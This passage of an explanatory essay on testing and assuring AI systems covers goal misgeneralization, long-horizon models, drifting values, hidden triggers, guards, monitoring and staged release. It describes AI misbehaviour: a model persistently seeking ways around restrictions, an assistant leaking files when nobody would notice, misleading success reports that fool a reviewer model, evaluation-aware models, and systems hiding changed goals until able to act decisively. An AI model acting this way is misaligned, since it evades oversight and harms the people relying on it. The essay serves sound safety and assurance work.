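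Someone watching for signs of confusion might not notice these faults, because the agents still act competently. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to estimate, from an agent's path, the probability that it is pursuing a goal rather than following an arbitrary pattern of movement. In a small grid world, the estimate was 99.99 percent both for an agent that went to the right place and for one that went to the wrong place, and 7 percent for an agent that got stuck. The networks in these experiments were small, so the results don't indicate how often current models misgeneralize.

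### From short chats to long tasks

AI models increasingly work alone for hours or days, and tests designed for short chats do not cover this well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behavior, and restored limited access after improving the model and its safeguards.

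The earlier evaluations had missed problems that take time to develop. Previous models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. A series of its actions could also lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, even though each step looked acceptable. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

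Persistence matters even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of getting around a restriction each time it tries. If it gives up after one attempt, it will pass 300 tests in a row 74 percent of the time. If it makes 500 attempts during a long task, it will succeed at least once in 39 percent of those tasks.

Short tests may not predict the risk of a long task, because they never create the conditions a model can face late in one. If a model had a constant one-in-10,000 chance of an unsafe act at each step, it would act unsafely at least once in about 0.1 percent of ten-step tasks and 18 percent of 2,000-step tasks. But by the 2,000th step, the model may be working from a long record of earlier results and failed attempts, with its original instructions far back in the context, and its failure rate per step could be quite different.

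OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It says doing better on tests based on actual incidents led to safer behavior in use, but it gives no figures. The model had also changed, along with how it was used. The new model was more persistent than earlier ones, so an older model might have shown fewer of these failures on the same tasks.

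Agents also depend on the software around the model, which manages its memory, runs its tools and enforces limits on what it can do. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly developers test this software in ten widely used agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44 percent of the lines in this code and 41 percent of its branches. The share of lines ranged from 5 to 93 percent across the agents. When the researchers inserted faults, the tests caught only about a third of them.

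Coverage was generally better where the model's output had a fixed format or few possible values, and worse where the code had to handle open-ended values or the changing state of a run. Those gaps presumably matter more as runs get longer. These figures measure coverage of the code around the model, so they don't directly measure the model's drives. But a fault in this code can make a safe model act unsafely, for example if the code deletes a warning about permissions when it shortens a long history. Using a new test-generation method, Xiong and colleagues found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

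### Strange drives on unfamiliar inputs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high reward in training. They argue that the same drives could lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or on inputs unlike those in training. Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic.

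Part of the argument is that a superintelligent system would pursue its long-term goals so intensely that even a small flaw in them would leave a world with almost nothing people value. Carlsmith accepts this for a system with such goals, but he doesn't think developers should build one. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely. He thinks the most important motivations for this are those that make a system reject harmful actions, and that these can be strange or imperfect without causing a disaster.

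He compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though they can make mistakes that no person would make, particularly on pictures altered to fool them. In the same way, an AI system needs to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, but it need not behave well on every possible input.

Carlsmith also questions how strange the drives will be. Models learn from human writing early in their development, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, although a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Their good behavior has also carried over fairly well to new inputs. He argues that if failures on unfamiliar inputs count as evidence of danger, successes should count as evidence of safety. When current models misbehave, he thinks they mostly pursue goals that people can recognize, such as completing a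 task.

This would narrow the testers' problem to situations in which the system could do serious harm, but the standard would still be very demanding. A classifier that gets 1 percent of unfamiliar pictures wrong may be useful, but a system that chose a catastrophic action in 1 percent of the situations that allowed one would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 such situations. A more persistent model may also find harmful options that a less persistent one would never find.

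Carlsmith acknowledges that the stranger a system's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply to a new case, and that a system with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other motivations fail to rule out. His argument also doesn't make systems that fake good behavior during tests any less worrying. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about systems of intermediate ability, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange drives to restrain systems smarter than people.

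### New training, memories and goals

The system can also change after testing. Further training can weaken a drive or hide it behind a cue, as it did with the models trained on insecure code. Further training can also correct a fault. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there. It went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

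Memory can change a system's behavior while the model's parameters stay the same. If the office assistant saves notes between sessions, its response to a request depends on those notes. Testers could treat the notes as part of the situation and the assistant as the same system with different inputs, but they can't list all the notes it might have saved after a year of work.

A system might also change by reasoning about its own drives, perhaps during a single task. Several theories suggest that such reasoning, or further training, could give some drives much more influence or combine many drives into one general goal.

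### Drives that take control

Shard theorists expect agentic drives, which plan toward a goal across many contexts, to eventually take control from simpler drives that work like reflexes. For example, a person's drive to be healthy may steer them away from a candy store, where their drive to eat candy would become active. The candy drive then gets no reinforcement, while the health drive continues to grow stronger.

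The earlier scoring formula shows how large the effect could be. If the candy drive adds 2 to the score for eating candy and the health drive adds 1 to the score for refusing it, the person eats the candy 73 percent of the time. If the health drive adds 5 instead, the person eats it 5 percent of the time.

An agentic drive could also change which situations arise. Suppose the office assistant's drive to finish tasks leads it to copy text out of files before checking who may read them. The copies carry no confidentiality label, so the drive to respect permissions may never become active. The assistant would still pass every test of that drive on labeled files, but those tests would be less relevant because its own copying had changed the conditions it works in.

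### Drives that merge

Ruthenis's *Value Formation* presents a toy model in which drives combine instead of competing:

1. Training gives a system many simple heuristics, each of which recommends certain actions in certain circumstances.
2. The system develops a general planner that can work out how to reach a chosen outcome. At first the heuristics direct it, and they can override its decisions.
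3. The planner examines when each heuristic is active and what it tends to achieve, then infers a goal from this.
4. It combines these goals into a smaller number of broader ones, which gradually replace the originals.

Combining the goals requires no further training and can happen while the system is running. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a man grows up wealthy and enjoys expensive cars and silk pillows. He later concludes that he really values anything that signals high status. He still likes cars and pillows, but he would readily trade them for yachts and champagne.

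The office assistant might similarly combine its drives to respect permissions and to please the user into a general goal of avoiding complaints. Leaks usually cause complaints, so it would continue to protect files whenever someone might notice a leak. If it were sure that nobody would find out, it would no longer have that reason to protect them. The new goal and the original drives would produce the same behavior in tests where every leak leads to a complaint, just as moving right and seeking the coin produced the same behavior in the CoinRun training levels.

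The result might also depend on the order of events. Ruthenis imagines someone who lives where spiders are rare, enjoys reading about them and decides that they like spiders. When they move somewhere with many spiders, being near one frightens them. If they had felt that fear first, they might never have formed a general liking for spiders. Two copies of one model could therefore develop different goals from different experiences. Ruthenis thinks this may be less likely in a model with fixed parameters, because the original heuristics remain and the system can combine them again.

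Alex Turner praised parts of this model but disagreed with its main conclusion. He saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control of the planner, which he thought probably developed from heuristics. He asked why a drive to care about people would support plans in which people die. Ruthenis replied that the planner would exploit any imperfection in that drive to make it fit better with the others. Turner also found the model too abstract for him to tell what it predicted, which makes the disagreement hard to settle with evidence. If he is right about the heuristics, a system could become much better at planning while its drives kept much of the influence that testers had measured.

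### Values that become more general

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a related process, in which a system comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader one. For instance, a person who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying when it seems useful. An AI system that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power over the world. The change could also be good, as when a system that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems comes to value benevolence toward others in general.

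Ngo thinks systems will have to balance simplicity against keeping their existing values, and that AI systems may generalize their values less than people do. But he says new kinds of input could trigger this generalization, so it might not happen until after release. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but seriously considers what to do with power only after winning an election. If new inputs did trigger it after release, a change in the conditions of use would also change the system, and testers could not treat the two sums in the formula separately.

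This also weakens the argument that a system with many drives is likely to be safe because some of those drives will be good. Ngo says negotiations between drives could leave some with almost no power. A drive that had prevented harm throughout testing might be one of them.

One commenter had proposed a nearly identical model but later abandoned it. They argued that a system has no reason to replace several things it values with a single broader value that explains them. It might use the broader value as a shortcut, but it would keep checking that the shortcut served the original values. Ngo replied that separate values often conflict and leave hard cases undecided, such as what counts as lying, so a capable system would have a reason to revise them.

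Researchers have directly observed goal misgeneralization and changes caused by further training. The accounts of agentic drives taking control, heuristics merging and values becoming more general are conjectures, supported mainly by arguments and comparisons with people. Ngo agrees that the last of these, value systematization, is very speculative. Testers could look for such changes by repeating the same tests throughout a long task, although forgotten instructions could also change the answers.

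### When retesting is enough

Retesting is most useful when testers know that something has changed, can reproduce the new conditions, and have time to finish before the next change. A developer's update usually meets all three requirements, because the developer knows about it in advance and can test the new model before releasing it. Testers need a new sample of requests, as they do after any repair. Even then, small risks add up. If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault over 26 updates in a year is 23 percent.

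When only the mix of requests changes, the new frequencies may be all testers need. In the earlier example, a log would show instructions inside files rising from about one a day to 500, and a short series of tests would probably reveal the problem. This works only if the log records where each instruction came from. When tasks become longer, testers also need to run tasks of the new length.

Changes to an assistant's memory are harder to test. Testers can copy the assistant's saved notes and run tests with them, but the results apply only to that set of notes. If 1,000 employees each have their own set, running 300 tests on each set would take 300,000 runs, and the notes might change the next day.

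If a system revised its goals during a task, the developer would have no new version to test first. Starting a new session might restore the original drives if the system had not saved its conclusions. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by limiting the length of tasks and what the system carries from one to the next, though this would make the system somewhat less useful. A system that had changed its goals might also hide the change. Ngo suggests that it could keep behaving as before until it could take more decisive action, so retesting before then would not reveal the change.

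## Evidence beyond behavioral tests

When testers can't list every situation an AI system might face, the people who deploy it can forbid it to act in the situations left off the list. Makers of driving automation already do this by defining an operational design domain, which states the conditions under which the system may operate, such as the type of road and the weather. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that driving is easier on freeways or in traffic jams than on city streets. Engineers can therefore establish that a system is safe in the easier conditions and require it to disengage everywhere else.

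Having the system hand over control in unlisted situations supports the premise that testers can list the situations that matter, because it reduces $u$, the share of use in unlisted situations. For example, if 5 percent of trips would be on roads nobody tested, and the system always hands over control there, those trips no longer add to the upper limit on its failure rate.

The list can still have gaps inside the domain. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco, where Cruise had a license to run self-driving taxis. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under one of the taxis, which dragged the victim several yards. Probably no test set included a pedestrian arriving in that way.

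Defining a domain also helps testers draw representative samples. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its measured accuracy will be 94 percent if nine-tenths of the test pictures are cats, but 86 percent if nine-tenths are dogs. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true figure would be 90.7 percent. Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the description of a domain, using automatic trains as his main case. The modeler specifies how often each condition occurs and how some depend on others, as temperature depends on season. An algorithm then calculates how often the conditions occur together, and testers can sample from the result. He argues that without this information, covering arrays and similar methods cannot support valid claims about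 a system's reliability.

### Recognizing the boundary

A limit on use works only if the system or its operator notices when the system has left the permitted domain. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a 2026 proposal for AI agents, leaving the domain cancels every guarantee that depends on it. The agent must then switch to a planned fallback, such as letting a person take over, to reach a safe state. The proposal leaves open what to do when conditions drift from those in which engineers certified the domain. A safe state can also be hard to define for office work, since an assistant that stops halfway through moving a folder may leave the files in two places.

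*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, and notes that earlier ones covered only features specific to vehicles, such as roads and weather. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to banking and insurance. It identifies 52 possible uses in nine lines of business, and describes the list as preliminary and likely to grow. An agent that receives a request outside its assessed domain should recognize this and halt, refuse, or pass the request to someone else.

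Suppose a company limits the office assistant to internal email, calendars and shared files, and 5 percent of its 10,000 daily requests fall outside that domain. A program that recognizes 90 percent of these will stop 450 a day and let 50 through. If it also stops 2 percent of permitted requests, that adds 190 mistaken stops a day, about 30 percent of the total. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to override the stops.

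Language makes these mistakes hard to avoid. An ordinary navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but no instrument can measure whether an email counts as office work, which may depend on facts that are not in the message. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a program checking a request to rewrite text may be unable to determine whether the user is improving their English or plagiarizing.

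A trigger can also lie inside the domain. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models became misaligned when a prompt asked for an answer formatted as a Python string. A software company would probably include such requests in its assistant's domain, so even a perfect check of the domain's boundary would let them through.

### Limiting what the system can do

A company can restrict actions instead of requests. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with guards, which are simpler programs that check what the component is about to do and block unsafe actions. A guard for the office assistant could check each recipient against a file's access list before the assistant sends anything. It would work the same way whether the request was urgent, came from an annoyed manager or mentioned a fishing trip. It could prevent a leak even if testers did not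 know what triggers one, so the safety of the whole system would depend less on all four premises.

But the guard needs accurate information about the situation. If a self-driving car's main perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same system will not detect them either. Similarly, an access-list guard can't protect confidential text that the assistant has copied into a new file without a label.

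Some harmful acts consist only of words. A guard could check the assistant's claim of success against a log of completed steps, but no such record exists for many misleading statements. The company could have a second language model review the assistant's reports. If 1 percent of reports are misleading and the reviewer catches 99 percent of them, one report in 10,000 will be misleading and pass review. But if a fifth of the misleading reports contain wording that always fools the reviewer, and it catches 99 percent of the rest, about one report in 480 will. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that two such components fail independently, although engineers can gain modest confidence that they do.

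Human reviewers who supervise an automated system tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so asking someone to approve every email may achieve little. Approval is more useful for a few irreversible actions that the reviewer has time to consider.

### Measuring coverage inside a model

Developers who can see a model's internal activity can also check how much of it their tests have exercised. An early measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's artificial neurons that become active in at least one test. Guo and colleagues explain that such measures are based on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behavior makes finding errors more likely. After surveying 89 papers, they still list how this kind of coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem.

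Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure coverage over a small number of features related to safety instead of over all neurons. The method has four steps:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activity in its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions along which this activity varies most, using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Each direction counts as one feature.
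3. Calculate how strongly every test prompt activates each feature.
4. Count the features that pass a threshold in at least one test, and the pairs of features that pass a threshold together in the same test.

The activation of feature $j$ by prompt $x$ is

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's internal activity, $\mu_0$ is the average activity over the 100 harmful prompts and $v_j$ is the direction of the feature. In one model, the prompts that most strongly activated one feature were about making weapons, and those for another were about self-harm. The 64 features form 2,016 pairs. Covering arrays also count pairs, but of features that testers have chosen, while these come from the model. Four further scores record which features dominate, how strongly they are active and how widely the prompts are spread.

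Wei and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters, using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added various kinds of prompts to an existing set of tests and measured the change in coverage. The table gives the average percentage increase across the three models for the six RACC scores and five neuron-based measures.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
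|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | 1.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

The neuron measures rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, so a tester could have raised them without improving the safety tests. Plain neuron coverage was already about 99 percent or higher before they added any prompts. RACC rose most when they added successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. On SorryBench, however, the increase from jailbreaks was only a fairly small amount larger than the increase from ordinary harmful prompts.

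In another experiment, the researchers used coverage to choose among candidate prompts, half of which were rewordings or harmless. After they had selected half of the SorryBench candidates, 70 percent of the prompts chosen with RACC were valid, compared with 25 percent of those chosen with the neuron measures and about 50 percent expected from random choice. This is good evidence that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily mean better safety tests.

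A high RACC score also has limits. In the Qwen model, the original prompts already covered practically 100 percent of feature pairs at the chosen threshold, so further tests could hardly raise the score. The prompt that added the most pair coverage to one test set was a harmless question, "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 features at once, which gives 276 pairs, or 14 percent of the total. Activating two features together does not show how the model would behave in every request that combines them.

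The score also depends on the 100 prompts that define the features. When Wei and colleagues used prompts from two categories of harm, tests from other categories scored 25 percent lower on average than tests from the same two. RACC can therefore help testers sample and combine known kinds of harmful request, but it can't identify the kinds they have left out. Harmless prompts add little to the score, so asking a model what to do when bored on a fishing trip would probably add little too, even though that was one of the questions that revealed the problem in the model trained on poisonous recipes. The experiments covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, and outside testers usually can't see the internal activity of commercial models.

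### Finding a trigger before it causes a failure

RACC evaluates a set of tests, but developers also want to know whether a model contains a dangerous trigger that no test has activated. Santos-Grueiro argues that evidence from inside the model is needed when it can respond to signs of being tested. To show that such models are possible, he fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply with a rule when a prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. He used ordinary supervised training and no harmful content.

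The maze-network edits and TURF, the tool that searches training data for the source of a bad answer, started from behavior researchers had already seen. Finding an unknown trigger is harder because researchers don't know what to look for. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged recent progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but thought it was still some way from giving safety engineers the understanding they need.

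Even an imperfect inspection could be valuable. If 2 percent of models have a certain kind of hidden trigger, and an inspection method detects 90 percent of those models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, a clear result lowers the chance that a model has the trigger from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses, behavioral testing would need about 220,000 clean tests to achieve the same reduction. A flagged model would have only about a 16 percent chance of containing the trigger, but developers would know where to look more closely.

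These benefits depend on knowing how often the method works. Researchers could measure this by planting triggers in models and trying to detect them, but planted triggers may be easier to find than those that training produces by accident. If the method detects only half of the accidental ones, a test that finds nothing still leaves about a 1.1 percent chance that a trigger exists, not much better than the original 2 percent.

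### Releasing in stages

Developers can also learn from real use, starting with a small group and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this can work for systems that need a very low failure rate. If testers know nothing else about a system, $n$ hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another $n$. But if examining its design has made them 95 percent confident that it has no faults, the same record makes another $10n$ hours without a failure likely. Engineers therefore need only enough evidence before release to support the first stage of use, which then provides evidence for the next, instead of testing for the system's whole lifetime.

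The table applies this tenfold rule to the office assistant, assuming that every test and use is clean.

| Stage | Clean tests and uses so far | Further uses supported | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, 1,000 requests a day | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Whole company, 10,000 requests a day | 33,000 | 330,000 | 33 days |
| Whole company, continued | 363,000 | 3.63 million | 363 days |

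The rule requires good reasons for the initial 95 percent. Engineers have far fewer such reasons for a trained network than for a conventional program, whose design they can inspect. The rule also depends on later use being like earlier use. If the small group consists of programmers, a month without failures is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the finance department. Koopman objects that early users face a higher risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the method ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage.

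Reviewing real requests helps testers find unlisted situations, notice changes in use, and check whether their test samples were representative. But a small random sample can miss a failure for a long time. If reviewers read a random 1 percent of requests and the assistant leaks one file a day, they have only an even chance of seeing a leak within 69 days. They would do better to read every request that involves an outside recipient or an irreversible action, along with a random sample of the rest.

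Automatic monitoring can miss failures too. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes an agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every tool it uses reports success, so a program that checks the log for errors may find nothing wrong.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them after release. After retesting an updated version, developers should again release it to a small group of users first, unless they can show that the update did not change the relevant behavior.

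Staged release limits how many people a failure affects, but it doesn't make the first failure acceptable. If the assistant's first serious mistake deletes the company's only copy of its records, it matters little that only 20 people were using it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest watching for less serious events that may come before a disaster. For a self-driving car, engineers might record each time it passes within a meter of a pedestrian. For the assistant, the company could record every transfer that a guard blocks, which would show when the assistant had tried to leak a file. A drive that stays off until its exact trigger appears may give no such warning.

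### Putting the evidence together

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case. The case consists of a main claim about a system, smaller claims that together imply the main one, evidence for each, and an explanation of why the evidence is good enough. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then see which step to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge the case like this, and want it to be strong enough that new information is unlikely to overturn it.

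The work starts with identifying hazards, before anyone writes a test. One established method is to consider what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would also consider what would happen if an output were dishonest, biased or offensive. Asking these questions about the assistant's progress reports would lead testers to consider a false claim of success even if nobody had thought of a drive to avoid admitting failure. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an analysis is feasible for AI systems with specific functions, including secretarial work, because testers can infer the hazards from the tasks. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, whose hazards depend on what people use it for.

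They also prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible, because nobody understands its workings well enough to rule out faults. One of their reasons is that language models work by statistical association and have no explicit model of the world, though they admit that models may form an implicit one, which could account for some of the models' surprising abilities. Developers who accept more evidence from training and testing will rely more on the model's own behavior and less on guards. An assurance case at least shows which choice they made.

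### A case for the office assistant

Suppose the company wants to claim that, in internal office work, the assistant sends a confidential file to an unauthorized person at most once in a million requests. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a modest level of assurance, far less strict than the one in a billion required for aircraft. The table shows how the company might support the claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
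|---|---|---|
| The assistant does only internal office work | Few tools, and a program that stops other requests | Requests that look ordinary but are not |
| It attempts a forbidden transfer in at most 1 percent of requests involving confidential files | 300 clean tests drawn from real requests | A trigger missing from the sample |
| The guard blocks at least 99 percent of forbidden transfers | 300 attempted transfers, all blocked | Files with missing labels |
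| The earlier evidence still applies | Retesting after updates, and review of real requests | Gradual changes that nobody notices |

If 1 percent of requests involve confidential files, the rate of leaks is at most $0.01\times0.01\times0.01$, or one in a million. At 10,000 requests a day, that is at most one leak every 100 days on average. Because the figure combines two 95 percent bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 percent.

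The multiplication also assumes that the guard blocks the assistant's actual attempts as reliably as it blocks the transfers in the tests. This fails if the assistant and the guard depend on the same label. Suppose 1 percent of the confidential files that people ask the assistant to send have lost their labels. The assistant's drive to respect permissions is active only when it sees a label, so it sends all of these files, and the guard lets them through because it relies on the label too. The assistant still attempts a forbidden transfer in only 1 percent of requests involving confidential files, and the guard still blocks every labeled file. But the leak rate is one in 10,000 requests, or one a day, which is a hundred times the claimed limit.

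The company could fix this by having the guard treat every unlabeled file as confidential and hold it until a person approves the transfer. Staff would have to wait for some harmless files, and the guard would still release a confidential file that someone had wrongly marked as public. Checking a sample of files marked public would show how often this mistake happens.

Even one failure involving permanent deletion of company records would be unacceptable, so the company should not rely on clean tests of the assistant to rule it out. It could instead deny the assistant permission to delete records permanently and keep backups that the assistant can't reach. The case would then depend on whether those restrictions work, which engineers can check in the usual way. None of this evidence would support a claim that the assistant has no other dangerous drives, so the company should not make one.
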